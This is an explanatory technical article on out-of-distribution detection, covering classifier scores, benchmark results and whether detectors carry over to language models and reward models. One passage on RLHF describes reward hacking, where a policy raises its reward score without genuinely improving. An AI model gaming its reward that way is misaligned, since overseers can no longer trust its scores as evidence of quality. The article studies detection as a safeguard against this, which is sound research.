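# Out-of-Distribution Detection Beyond Classifiers: Reward Models and Generated Text

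## How out-of-distribution detection works on a classifier

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the task of identifying, while a machine-learning model is in use, inputs that differ from its training data. A network trained to classify photographs of animals will still label a photograph of a car as an animal, often with high confidence. An OOD detector is a second, usually much simpler procedure that runs alongside the network and flags the car so that a person or a fallback system can take over. Researchers built and tested most detectors on image classifiers, which assign each picture to one of a fixed list of categories. Many models in wide use today are not classifiers. Language models write open-ended text, and reward models, which developers use to train language models, give a piece of text a single score. A detector made for image classifiers may or may not work on either kind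 of model, and the details of what detectors compute help explain this uncertainty.

### Scores, thresholds and error rates

Every detector needs a reference distribution to compare inputs against, usually the training data. An input drawn from the reference distribution is in-distribution, and anything else is OOD. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) found no stricter definition in the earlier literature, so they propose one in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for image detectors. Under their definition, a second distribution is OOD if there are regions that hold nearly all of its probability and practically none of the reference distribution's. Both distributions cover inputs together with their labels. A car is therefore OOD for an animal classifier, because the animal data never contains a car labeled "car".

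Benchmarks sort OOD inputs into near and far by how much they differ from the training data. CIFAR-10, for example, is a collection of small photographs in ten classes such as airplane, bird and truck. Its near-OOD sets show other everyday objects, while its far-OOD sets show handwritten digits, house numbers, surface textures and scenery.

A detector gives each input $x$ an OOD score $s(x)$, where higher means less familiar, and flags the input when $s(x)$ reaches a threshold $\lambda$. Engineers normally set $\lambda$ using only in-distribution data, for instance so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, because nobody has a sample of every kind of input that might appear later.

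Two measures are the most common in the literature. The first, AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), needs no threshold. It is the chance that a random OOD input scores higher than a random in-distribution one. Suppose three OOD inputs score 5, 4 and 2, and three in-distribution inputs score 3, 1 and 0. The OOD input scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (the exception is 2 against 3), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value below 0.5 means that the detector tends to score in-distribution inputs higher than OOD ones.

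FPR95 is the false positive rate at the threshold that correctly identifies 95% of the target class, but papers differ on which class is the target. OpenOOD uses the OOD inputs. With 100 OOD inputs and 1,000 familiar ones, if the threshold that flags 95 of the OOD inputs also flags 300 of the familiar ones, FPR95 is 30%. Other researchers use the familiar inputs as the target. If the threshold that accepts 950 of the familiar inputs also accepts 40 of the OOD inputs, FPR95 is 40%. The same detector can produce both figures on the same data, so FPR95 values are comparable across papers only if the papers use the same target class.

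Neither measure reflects how rare OOD inputs are. If 10 of 10,000 inputs are OOD, a detector with an FPR95 of 30% in OpenOOD's sense catches nine or ten of them but also raises about 3,000 false alarms.

### Four detectors

A classifier with $K$ classes ends in $K$ numbers called logits, $f_1(x), \dots, f_K(x)$, one for each class. The softmax function turns them into probabilities that sum to one:

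$$p_c(x) = \frac{e^{f_c(x)}}{\sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}}$$

The simplest detector takes the largest of these probabilities and treats a low value as a sign of unfamiliarity, so that $s(x) = -\max_c p_c(x)$. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed this maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*. They did not regard it as a good measure of confidence, since random noise fed to a classifier of handwritten digits produced a top probability of 91%. The baseline works as long as familiar inputs tend to get higher values than unfamiliar ones, and mostly they do. With CIFAR-10 as the reference and photographs of scenes as the OOD set, the AUROC was 0.95. Hendrycks and Gimpel also used the score to separate the classifier's right answers on CIFAR-10 from its wrong ones, with an AUROC of 0.93. They treated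 this as a different problem from OOD detection; a classifier can be right about an unfamiliar input or wrong about a familiar one.

The energy score replaces the largest probability with a sum over all the logits:

$$E(x) = -\log \sum_{i=1}^{K} e^{f_i(x)}$$

Higher energy means the input is less familiar to the classifier. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu et al., 2020) introduced energy as a score for detecting out-of-distribution inputs, partly because densities from deep generative models had proved unreliable for this purpose. The paper's formula has an extra temperature parameter, set to 1 here.

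Maximum softmax probability and energy can rank the same inputs differently. Suppose a three-class classifier gives one input the logits (6, 1, 0). The exponentials are about 403.4, 2.7 and 1, which sum to 407.1, so the maximum softmax probability is 403.4/407.1 = 0.99 and the energy is −log 407.1 = −6.01. A second input has logits (1, 0.5, 0). Its exponentials sum to 5.37, its maximum softmax probability is 0.51 and its energy is −1.68. By both scores, the second input is less familiar than the first. A third input has logits (1, −4, −5), each 5 lower than the first input's. Subtracting a constant from every logit does not change the softmax, so the maximum is still 0.99, but the energy rises to −1.01, which makes the third input the least familiar of the three by energy.

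Energy keeps the overall level of the logits, while softmax discards it. Liu and colleagues write the relation as $\log \max_c p_c(x) = E(x) + f_{\max}(x)$, where $f_{\max}$ is the largest logit. Familiar inputs tend to have low energy and a high top logit, so the two tendencies partly cancel in the softmax score. In their example, a CIFAR-10 photograph and a picture of a house number have top probabilities of 1.0 and 0.99 but energies of −11.19 and −7.11. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar images, energy cut the average share of OOD images wrongly accepted across six datasets from 51% to 33%. Average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919.

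In *A Baseline Analysis of Reward Models' Ability To Accurately Analyze Foundation Models*, LeVine, Pikus and colleagues (2023) give an intuition for why familiar inputs have low energy. Training raises the logit for a class on inputs that resemble that class's examples, so the sum over classes measures resemblance to the training set as a whole. Liu and colleagues go further and argue that the training loss itself pushes energy down on training data. But the loss depends only on the softmax probabilities, which do not change when every logit for an input moves by the same amount, so the loss does not fix the level of the energy score. Low energy on familiar inputs is instead a common tendency of trained classifiers, which experiments can test.

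Two other detectors ignore the logits and work on features, the vector $\phi(x)$ of activations in the network's next-to-last layer. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, use the labels of the training data to compute a mean feature vector $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix $\Sigma$, shared by all classes, which records how much the features vary around those means in each direction. The OOD score is the squared Mahalanobis distance to the closest class:

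$$s(x) = \min_c \; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^{\top}\, \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c)$$

The inverse covariance scales each deviation according to how much the training features vary in that direction. A deviation of 2 adds 1 to the score in a direction where the features have variance 4, but adds 16 where the variance is 0.25, because the training features rarely vary that much in that direction.

Lee and colleagues assume that the features of each class follow a Gaussian distribution. Their reason is that Gaussian classes with a shared covariance lead to exactly the softmax form of classifier. The implication runs only one way, though, and a softmax classifier can have features of another shape. Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a standard test of normality on each class's features and rejected the Gaussian assumption. Their own detector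 does without it. It scales every feature vector to length one, $z = \phi(x)/\lVert\phi(x)\rVert$, stores the vectors of the whole training set, and scores a new input by its distance to the $k$-th nearest of them:

$$s(x) = \lVert z - z_{(k)} \rVert$$

The CIFAR-10 experiments used $k = 50$. On the same network, again with 95% of familiar images accepted, the nearest-neighbour score missed an average of 29% of OOD images and the Mahalanobis distance missed 38%. The results varied widely with the type of image. The Mahalanobis distance missed only 9% of house numbers, compared with 28% for nearest neighbours, but it missed 84% of scenery, compared with 48%.

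### What the detectors take from classification

All of this leans on properties that an image benchmark supplies so reliably that nobody needs to mention them.

A classifier has a fixed list of classes, which determines what counts as OOD. A blurred photograph of a dog is in-distribution for a dog classifier, because "dog" is on the list, and a sharp photograph of a car is not. Detectors have no access to this rule, and their scores don't always follow it. When Zhang and colleagues added corrupted, restyled and newly collected pictures of the known classes to the in-distribution images from ImageNet (a collection of over a million photographs in a thousand categories), the near-OOD AUROC of maximum softmax probability fell from 0.76 to 0.61. Researchers can call this drop a failure because the class list settles which images are in-distribution.

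The feature methods also need labels that sort the features into clusters. The Mahalanobis distance uses the labels directly, to compute a mean for every class. The nearest-neighbour score doesn't use them directly, but it benefits from how they shaped the features during training. When Sun and colleagues retrained their network with a loss that pulls images of the same class together, the share of OOD images that went undetected fell from 29% to 11%.

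Softmax and energy scores compare or combine several logits for a single input. With ten or a thousand classes, the logits form a pattern that a score can use, such as one high value among low ones, roughly equal values, or low values throughout.

Finally, there is one known training set. The feature methods need it to compute means or store neighbours. Every method needs a sample of familiar data to set the threshold, and the experimenter must be sure that the OOD images were not in the training data. Zhang and colleagues removed more than a thousand images from each of two of their CIFAR-10 test sets because the images' content overlapped with the known classes.

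### Results on image benchmarks

Even when all four conditions hold, results depend heavily on the setting. The AUROCs below come from Zhang and colleagues, who ran the detectors on a small network for CIFAR-10 and on ResNet-50, a widely used image network, for ImageNet.

| Detector | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-10, far | ImageNet, near | ImageNet, far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.85 |
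| Energy | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.76 | 0.89 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.84 | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.90 |

Energy mostly loses its advantage over the 2016 baseline here, except on far OOD for ImageNet. The Mahalanobis distance is close to guessing on near OOD for ImageNet, but the relative Mahalanobis distance, a variant that subtracts the distance to a broad background distribution, scores 0.77 on the same test. A respectable AUROC can still come with many false alarms. *AOE* (2026), which retests the baseline on OpenOOD, reports an FPR95 of 48% alongside the AUROC of 0.88 on near OOD for CIFAR-10.

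*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 detectors on 56 versions of ResNet-50, all trained on ImageNet, that differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best on all of them. The type of OOD data accounted for 34% of the variance in AUROC, and the pairing of detector and training recipe accounted for another 21%, far more than the choice of either alone. Several of the strongest detectors performed best on the standard recipe, which their inventors had probably used when developing them. Changing only the training recipe can therefore make a detector much less effective.

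Krumpl and colleagues also examined the difference between an unfamiliar input and a wrong answer. When used to separate correctly classified ImageNet pictures from misclassified ones, maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.85, nearest neighbours 0.63, and GRAM, a detector that looks for unusual correlations among activations, 0.50, which is chance level. GRAM was still one of the best at finding OOD images, so a detector can be good at recognising unfamiliar inputs but unable to detect errors. Maximum softmax probability responds to both and confuses them. It separated OOD images from correctly classified familiar ones with an AUROC of 0.91, but from misclassified familiar ones with only 0.68.

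### Language models and reward models

A language model reads text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts one token at a time. Given a prompt $x$, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, picks one, appends it to the text and repeats the step with the longer text. The probability of a whole response $y$ with $T$ tokens is the product of the steps:

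$$p(y \mid x) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} p(y_t \mid x, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Each step of text generation looks like classification, with a softmax over a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens. But the classes are possible next tokens, and they do not sort the inputs into kinds. The model computes logits over the same vocabulary for a contract and a nursery rhyme, and "the" may be a good next token in both. The response as a whole has no class, and usually many different responses would be acceptable.

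A reward model judges responses. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes the usual construction. Developers take a language model and add a scalar head, a small final layer that turns the model's internal representation of the prompt and response, read at the last token, into one number $r(x, y)$, the reward. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a record of which one a judge preferred. To connect rewards to preferences, developers use the Bradley-Terry model, under which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the difference of their rewards:

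$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

If two responses have rewards of 2 and 1, the first has a 73% chance of being preferred. The training loss for a pair is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big)$, where $y_c$ is the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In this example the loss is 0.31 if the judge chose the first response and 1.31 if the judge chose the second, and training adjusts the network to make the average loss small. As Lambert points out, adding the same constant to every reward changes none of these probabilities (rewards of 102 and 101 also give 73%), so a reward has meaning only in comparison with another.

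The reward model then provides the training signal for a language model, called the policy. In each round, the policy writes responses to a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the learning algorithm changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more probable. This is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Because the policy changes every round, the responses that the reward model scores can drift away from those in the preference data. Some of this drift may lead to reward hacking, in which the policy raises its reward without improving by the standard that the reward was meant to capture. A detector that could flag such responses as unfamiliar would be useful.

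### Whether the detectors carry over

Reward models only partly meet the four conditions of classification. A reward model gives each response a single number instead of a row of logits. Its labels rank responses within a pair rather than sorting them into clusters, and its developers do not always release the training data. People have still adapted the detectors to reward models. LeVine and colleagues, for example, compute an energy from the two rewards of a pair instead of from class logits. The adapted formulas will nearly always return a number, but it may no longer track how familiar the input is to the model.

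Text itself probably doesn't prevent out-of-distribution (OOD) detection. In 2016, Hendrycks and Gimpel applied their baseline to a model trained to classify film reviews as positive or negative, and it separated film reviews from product reviews with an AUROC of 0.95. The baseline did worse on near OOD. With a part-of-speech tagger trained on newspaper text, its AUROC was 0.80 against tweets and 0.61 against blogs. The kind of output seems to be a bigger problem than text, and a few experiments on models that predict a quantity support this.

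Zhang and colleagues took a network that estimates a person's age from a photograph of their face and tested it on pictures of textures and places, which are very different from faces. Maximum softmax probability reached an AUROC of 0.58 on textures and 0.40 on places, while energy reached 0.45 and 0.64. They read this as a sign that the framework applies to other tasks, since on each dataset some detector beat chance by about ten points. That seems generous, because anyone using the system has to choose a detector before knowing which pictures will arrive, and either detector scores below chance on one of the two datasets. The results were this mixed even though the network kept a classifier's structure, with a softmax over the ages from 0 to 100.

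The results are worse in *MOOD* (2026), a benchmark for models that predict properties of materials. Across 264 settings, every unsupervised detector had a median AUROC within 0.01 of chance. Distance methods did best, but even choosing the best one for each setting after the fact gave an average AUROC of only 0.55. The scores did contain some information about prediction error. When used to decide which predictions to withhold, they closed up to 37% of the gap between random and perfect withholding.

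These failures on ages and materials do not settle whether out-of-distribution detection works on reward models or language models, but they show that success on image classifiers is not enough evidence that it will. Transfer has to be tested on the models in question. A fair test fixes in advance the reference distribution and a set of departures from it, both near and far, that nobody has used to tune the detector. It then measures the AUROC for telling unfamiliar inputs from familiar ones, and the AUROC for telling the model's bad outputs from its good ones. A bad output is a preference for the wrong response in a pair, or a generated text that a competent reader would reject. A detector that stays well above 0.5 on the first measurement across all the departures has transferred as a detector of unfamiliarity. To be useful as a warning of error, it must also do so on the second. Which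 of likelihood, energy and feature distance stay well above 0.5 on the first measurement for reward models and generated text, and do any of them do so on the second?

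## What "in-distribution" means for open-ended language

Computing an AUROC requires two sets of inputs, so anyone testing a detector on text must first decide which texts count as in-distribution. For an image classifier, the class list mostly settles this, but open-ended text has no class list. Almost every text longer than a sentence or two is new, so a detector that flagged every text absent from the training data would flag nearly everything, including an ordinary complaint about a late parcel. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about $10^{94}$ different sequences of 20 tokens. Most are gibberish, but the sensible ones still far outnumber anything a training set could hold.

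"In-distribution" therefore has to mean "similar to some body of text", but the standard definitions don't specify which one. *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), an early paper on image detectors, assumes two distinct distributions, one of which supplied the training data, and defines the problem as telling which one an image came from. The survey *Generalized Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) requires only that researchers define the distribution to suit their application. A recent tutorial, *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2026), gives the usual answer, that a model's training set defines what is OOD. This definition is enough for a classifier with one training set, but a language model normally has several.

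### Candidate reference distributions

Developers pretrain a language model on a large collection of text, fine-tune it on a smaller set of instructions with good responses, and often train it further on human preferences. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AIs Are the Missing Paradigm for Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Foundation Models*, treat each stage as a separate reference distribution. Under their definition, an input is OOD for a stage if it is unlikely under that stage's data, and OOD for the whole model if it is OOD for any stage relevant to the task. For example, a coding request in an odd format may resemble the pretraining data but not the fine-tuning data. If the model then fails, the cause is probably too little training on such instructions rather than a lack of programming knowledge. The definition is useful, but Wang and colleagues leave the user to decide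 which stages are relevant, which takes most of the effort in applying it.

The pretraining corpus is the broadest candidate, but it is also the hardest to inspect because developers often publish little or nothing about it. *OODBench* (2026), a benchmark for models that take both images and text, tries to measure whether images are OOD. It estimates, with 95% confidence, that at least 90% of open models have training data that overlaps by no more than 5% with a set of OOD images from the training split of COCO, a public photo collection. Nobody can run the same check on a model whose corpus is secret. The OOD test set for closed models uses images from COCO's validation split, which the estimate covers only indirectly.

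Suresh, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *At the Edge of Understanding*, avoided the problem by training a small model from scratch on simple stories with almost no spelling mistakes, so that any typo was OOD by construction. They also tested larger models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with typos added to the questions. Typos in 5% of the words reduced the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B from 67% to 51%. Llama's pretraining data almost certainly included many typos, since web text is full of them, so the presence of a kind of input in the pretraining corpus is only weak evidence that a model will handle it well.

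Suresh and colleagues define OOD by the model's internal activations. They use a sparse autoencoder, a second network that represents these activations as a small number of active features. Unfamiliar inputs tend to need more features, nearly 30% more in the small model when every word had a typo. This definition still requires a choice of reference data. The autoencoder for Llama learned from chatbot conversations, so those conversations determine what counts as normal.

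"In-distribution" can be defined by the fine-tuning set, which is much smaller than a pretraining corpus and available to whoever did the fine-tuning. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022) did this for a model that summarises news in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*. They treated BBC articles as in-distribution, articles from other publishers as near OOD, and forum posts and chats as far OOD. This works well for a model with one narrow job. But a general assistant's fine-tuning examples cover only a small part of what the developer wants it to do, and most reasonable requests will differ from all of them in some respect.

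Another option, for responses but not prompts, is to use the model's own usual output as the reference. Anyone with access to the model can sample as much of it as they need. But a model's usual output can still be useless. Ren and colleagues' summariser, trained on BBC articles, often responded to CNN articles with "All images are copyrighted". If the reference were built from its CNN summaries, that sentence would count as in-distribution.

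The last candidate is deployment traffic, for example all the requests a service received last month. This suits an operator who wants to notice change, and *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, compares the task to monitoring a system that keeps moving. But the reference changes with the traffic, so if thousands of users begin to ask for something the model does badly, those requests will be in-distribution within weeks. The same text counts a model's goals, its interaction protocol and the rule for scoring its answers as part of the distribution. A company that starts to grade answers on brevity has changed the distribution in this sense, but a detector that reads only prompts could not detect the change.

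All four candidates are bodies of text. A different kind of criterion sorts inputs by whether the model handles them correctly, which *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) calls the model's scope. Two models with the same training data must agree on which inputs are OOD, but they can differ on which inputs are in scope, since one may simply be better. Wang and colleagues define a related set with a tolerance $\varepsilon$. They allow for any adjustment of the model that is practical to make. For the model as it stands, with parameters $\theta$, the set is

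$$\mathcal{R}_{\varepsilon} = \{\, x : \mathbb{E}[L(f_\theta(x), y)] \le \varepsilon \,\}$$

where $L$ measures how bad the output $f_\theta(x)$ is when $y$ is correct. For a classifier, $L$ can be 0 for a right label and 1 for a wrong one. For a letter or a summary, many outputs are acceptable, and somebody has to supply a grader before the set means anything.

### One request, five answers

Suppose a company fine-tunes a multilingual model on English requests and responses, then puts it online. A user asks in Swahili for a short note to a landlord about a broken tap. The same request in English would be ordinary.

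| Criterion | Is the Swahili request in-distribution? |
|---|---|
| Pretraining corpus | Probably, if the corpus has a fair amount of Swahili |
| Fine-tuning set | By task yes, by language no |
| Model's usual outputs | Applies only to the reply: one in English would be usual, one in Swahili unusual |
| Deployment traffic | Yes for a service popular in Kenya, no for one used mostly in Ohio |
| Correct handling | Unknown until someone who reads Swahili judges the reply |

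The disagreement matters in practice because a detector based on usual outputs would pass a reply in English, which the user may not be able to read, and flag a good one in Swahili. Even with the fine-tuning set as the reference, whether the request is in-distribution depends on the features the detector uses. A detector that counts shared words would put the request very far from the English examples, while one that uses the model's internal representation might put it close to them if the model represents a sentence and its translation similarly.

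### Support, density and typicality

Even with the reference and the features fixed, a text can belong to a distribution in three senses.

The support of a distribution is the set of texts that it gives any probability. A softmax never produces an exact zero, so every possible string, including gibberish, is in the support of an ordinary language model. If the reference is instead the list of texts in a training set, almost nothing else is in its support, so neither version gives a usable test.

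Density replaces the yes-or-no test with a threshold, so an input is in-distribution if its density (for text, simply its probability) is high enough. But a text can be probable and still very odd. In *Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them*, Arora, Huang and He (2021) fine-tuned a language model on sentence pairs from MNLI, a dataset for deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They then tested it on the same kind of pairs with "and true is true" added five times. People would easily notice the padding, but repetition is easy to predict, and the model assigned the padded versions higher probability than the originals. As a result, perplexity detected the padded versions with an AUROC of only 0.20.

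A sample is typical of a distribution if it resembles what the distribution usually produces. The most probable sample can be atypical. If a coin is biased towards heads, the most probable result of many flips is all heads, but a long series of real flips almost never comes out that way. Typicality seems closest to what people mean by "familiar", and it would exclude the padded sentences. But it can be defined in several ways. The Swahili request, for example, is typical in length and politeness but not in vocabulary. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) object in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that these definitions lead to very different detectors, with no principled way to choose among them.

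### Semantic shift and background shift

Arora and colleagues classify OOD texts by which features have changed. They divide the features of a text $x$ into semantic features $\phi_s$, which are related to the label $y$, and background features $\phi_b$, which are independent of it, so $p(\phi_b \mid y) = p(\phi_b)$. For a model that sorts reviews into positive and negative, "beautifully" is a semantic feature and "movie" is a background one. Moving from film reviews to book reviews is mostly background shift, because people praise books and films in much the same words. Semantic shift occurs, for example, when a flight-booking system receives a request for meal vouchers, which fits none of its categories.

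If the two kinds of feature are also independent of each other, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x) \propto p(\phi_s \mid y)\, p(y)$$

and the background features drop out. A score based on a classifier's confidence should therefore miss background shift, while the probability of the whole text should respond to both kinds.

Perplexity detected OOD text better than maximum softmax probability on 11 of 12 pairs of datasets that differ in background. Maximum softmax probability did better on two pairs where the OOD texts came from unseen classes, with AUROCs of 0.79 against 0.60 for news topics and 0.89 against 0.75 for encyclopedia topics.

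Perplexity can detect a background shift without showing whether the shift will reduce a model's accuracy. A sentiment model trained on sentences from film reviews scored 93.8% on held-out sentences and 94.4% on reviews of local businesses, even though perplexity separated the two sets almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.99. For another pair of datasets, both testing whether one sentence follows from another, perplexity had an AUROC of 0.95, but accuracy fell by 23 points.

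The distinction is harder to apply to generated text, which has no label. The response is the natural replacement for $y$, but nearly every feature of a prompt affects what a good response looks like. Formality is a background feature for a sentiment classifier, but an assistant should usually answer a formal letter formally. The language of a review doesn't affect whether it is positive, but the language of a request affects every word of the reply. Taken literally, the definition would make the Swahili request a semantic shift for the assistant and a background shift for the classifier, and would leave the assistant with hardly any background features.

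### A legal test set that looked familiar

Ren and colleagues also trained a model to translate between English and French, and tested nine scores on nine datasets that they counted as OOD. All nine scores failed on a dataset of legal text, with AUROCs between 0.36 and 0.51, seven of them below 0.5. The same scores often did well on the other datasets. The relative Mahalanobis distance of the input, for example, reached 0.96 on verses from the Koran and 0.97 on subtitles, but only 0.39 on legal text.

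The legal sentences, at 0.39, looked *more* familiar than held-out sentences from the training source. The figure dropped to 0.27 when Ren and colleagues took their background data from a different web collection. They conclude that their method is robust to the choice of background, which is true of the ranking of datasets but less so of this result.

To find out why, they used samples of 1,000 sentences to measure how much of each test set's wording also occurred in the training data. Of the distinct words in the legal sample, 48.8% appeared in the training sample, the highest share for any test set, compared with 45.4% for the held-out sentences. Averaged over sequences of one to four words, the overlap was 7.7% for legal text, 8.3% for held-out sentences, and at most 5.1% for every other test set. The samples are small, but they were the same size for every dataset.

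The translations of legal text were also good. They scored 53.8 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation, compared with 41.8 for the held-out sentences. Legal prose is formulaic, which may inflate BLEU, but legal text also scored highest of all the datasets on BLEURT, a learned measure of quality.

Whether the detectors were wrong about the legal text depends on the definition of OOD. Under the 2017 definition, the text is OOD because its distribution differs from that of the training data as a whole, so the detectors failed. A stricter standard would count a text as OOD only if similar texts are rare in the training data. The legal sentences seem to lie where the training data are fairly dense, perhaps because those data already contained a lot of official prose. If they do, most of them are not OOD by the stricter standard, and the detectors were right to classify them as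 in-distribution.

The label seems more likely to be wrong than the detector. If the reference is the heights of all adults, a group containing only people between 169 and 171 centimetres tall has a very different distribution. The difference is obvious from the full list of heights, but no individual height is unusual. A difference in distribution is a property of a whole collection, while an OOD detector classifies one input at a time. Labelling every text from a new source as OOD ignores this and counts it as an error when a detector accepts ordinary inputs.

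The detectors also responded to more than translation quality. A set of 2014 news articles had a higher BLEURT score than the held-out sentences (0.73 versus 0.67), but the relative Mahalanobis distance still separated the two with an AUROC of 0.80.

Farquhar and Gal (2022), in *What 'Out-of-Distribution' Is and Is Not*, criticise defining out-of-distribution (OOD) data as data from a different distribution. They argue that the term is so ambiguous that people may believe they have made progress on OOD data in general when their result holds only in limited cases. They distinguish four kinds of OOD data (transformed, related, complement and synthetic distributions) and offer a template for stating which shifts a result covers.

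### The argument that detectors measure the wrong thing

Li and colleagues direct a more sweeping criticism at the detectors. Their argument has roughly these steps:

1. An OOD detector should estimate whether an input came from a distribution other than the reference.
2. A classifier learns features that separate its own classes. Nothing in its training rewards features that would set other inputs apart, so a large distance between features is not the same as being OOD.
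3. A classifier's uncertainty is about which of its classes to choose. An in-distribution input can be ambiguous, and an OOD input can fall clearly into one class.
4. The density of the reference data is not enough either, because whether an input is OOD also depends on how probable it is under the alternatives.
5. So none of the usual scores estimates the right quantity, and no adjustment of the formula or increase in scale will fully repair them.

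To support the claim about features, Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise aeroplanes, cats and trucks, and then showed it dogs. Training had not required the network to tell dogs from cats, and the Mahalanobis distance separated dogs from the known classes with an AUROC of only 0.54. They also trained linear classifiers on the features of both familiar and OOD images, which no real detector can do because the OOD images are not available in advance. On a difficult OOD set, the error was still above 5%, even with features from a very large pretrained model.

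Their evidence on uncertainty includes a test of a language model trained on MNLI. They set the confidence threshold so that 95% of familiar examples passed. More than 95% of examples from SNLI, another dataset for the same task, also passed, as did more than 92% from QNLI, which pairs questions with sentences. Confidence clearly failed to reveal that the text came from a new source. But when Arora and colleagues tried a similar classifier on SNLI, its accuracy fell only from 85% to 80%, so much of that confidence was probably justified.

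The point about density follows from Bayes' rule. With OOD and in-distribution (ID) as the two possible sources, the odds that an input is OOD are

$$\frac{p(\mathrm{OOD} \mid x)}{p(\mathrm{ID} \mid x)} = \frac{p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})}{p(x \mid \mathrm{ID})} \cdot \frac{p(\mathrm{OOD})}{p(\mathrm{ID})}$$

and a density model of the reference data supplies only $p(x \mid \mathrm{ID})$. Li and colleagues give an example in which a worse density model makes a better detector. The reference is a normal distribution with mean 0 and the OOD data are normal with mean 2, both with variance 1. A perfect model of the reference flags values far from 0 in either direction, and its AUROC is 0.86. A model that wrongly puts the mean at an enormous negative number flags large values only. Its AUROC is 0.92, because the OOD data happen to lie on that side.

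Replies to the argument dispute different steps. Zhang and Wischik (2022), in *Falsehoods That ML Researchers Believe About OOD Detection*, had already accepted that density alone fails, and defend the likelihood ratio as a principled method rather than a patch. If both densities in the ratio were known, it would be the best possible score. In practice, $p(x \mid \mathrm{OOD})$ is unknown, so every method needs a stand-in for it. Using the density alone amounts to assuming that OOD inputs are spread evenly over all possible strings, which poorly describes what people type.

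Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2025), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, apply this to language. They treat the text of one domain as a small region inside human language, which is a small region inside the set of all strings. The fine-tuned model represents the domain, and the pretrained model it came from represents human language. The score is $p_{\text{base}}(x)/p_{\text{fine-tuned}}(x)$. With newsgroup posts as the reference, it reached AUROCs of at least 0.995 on three far-OOD datasets.

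This answers the objection about density, but it requires an assumption about what OOD inputs look like. Li and colleagues doubt that such assumptions hold in general, because the OOD inputs that turn up in use can be different every time. The ratio also uses the fine-tuning set as its reference, so it would probably flag the Swahili request even if the model could answer it well.

The claim about features applies less strongly to language models than to the classifiers that Li and colleagues studied. A classifier trained only to tell cats from trucks can ignore the features that distinguish dogs, but training a language model to predict every next word encourages it to represent a text's topic, style and language, since all of them affect which word comes next. A distance computed from those features may still weight the wrong ones, which Li and colleagues found to be a large source of error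 in image models.

One can also accept most of the argument's steps and still use the detectors. Li and colleagues grant that existing methods sometimes do reasonably well on benchmarks, and a score can measure the wrong quantity and still correlate with the right one. Their argument shows that this correlation is not guaranteed, so experiments have to establish whether it holds for a given model and kind of shift.

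*Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* argues that if the purpose is to catch a model's mistakes, estimating where an input came from is the wrong aim, even for a perfect detector. In its experiments, very good OOD results could give a false impression of safety, and ranking detectors by OOD performance did not identify the best one for catching errors. The legal translations support this view, since a perfect detector of new sources would have withheld the best output the model produced. But testing a detector of mistakes requires graded outputs, and there are none for a kind of request that nobody anticipated. In that case, an operator may only be able to get a warning that the input is unfamiliar.

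## What "in-distribution" means for a preference score

A reward model scores a prompt and a response together, and it learns to do so from comparisons between two responses to the same prompt. Its input can therefore be unfamiliar in more ways than a photograph given to an image classifier. The prompt, the response, or the combination of the two can be new. Two responses can also differ in a way that none of the training comparisons covered.

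### Four things that can be unfamiliar

Suppose a cookery site trains a reward model on its own preference data. The prompts ask for everyday dishes. One language model wrote all the responses, which are short numbered recipes for the requested dish. Each comparison pairs a correct recipe with one that contains a mistake. Each row of the table differs from this data in only one way.

| What is unfamiliar | Prompt | What the model has to score |
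|---|---|---|
| The prompt | How do I cook a crocodile steak? | An ordinary numbered recipe for fried steak |
| The response | How do I make pancakes? | A correct pancake recipe in rhyming couplets |
| The pairing | How do I make pancakes? | A correct numbered recipe for roast chicken |
| The contrast | How do I make pancakes? | Two correct numbered recipes, one for thin pancakes and one for fluffy ones |

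Most research covers both the prompt and the response. In *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model*, Lin, Seto and colleagues (2024) call a change in the prompts a prompt shift, and a change in the responses to the same kind of prompts a response shift. They produced a response shift by having a different language model answer the prompts of a public dataset. For a prompt shift, they trained on summaries of Reddit posts and tested on summaries of news articles. The second test also changes the responses, because a summary of a news article reads differently from a summary of a forum post. With open-ended text, it is hard to change the prompts without also changing the responses.

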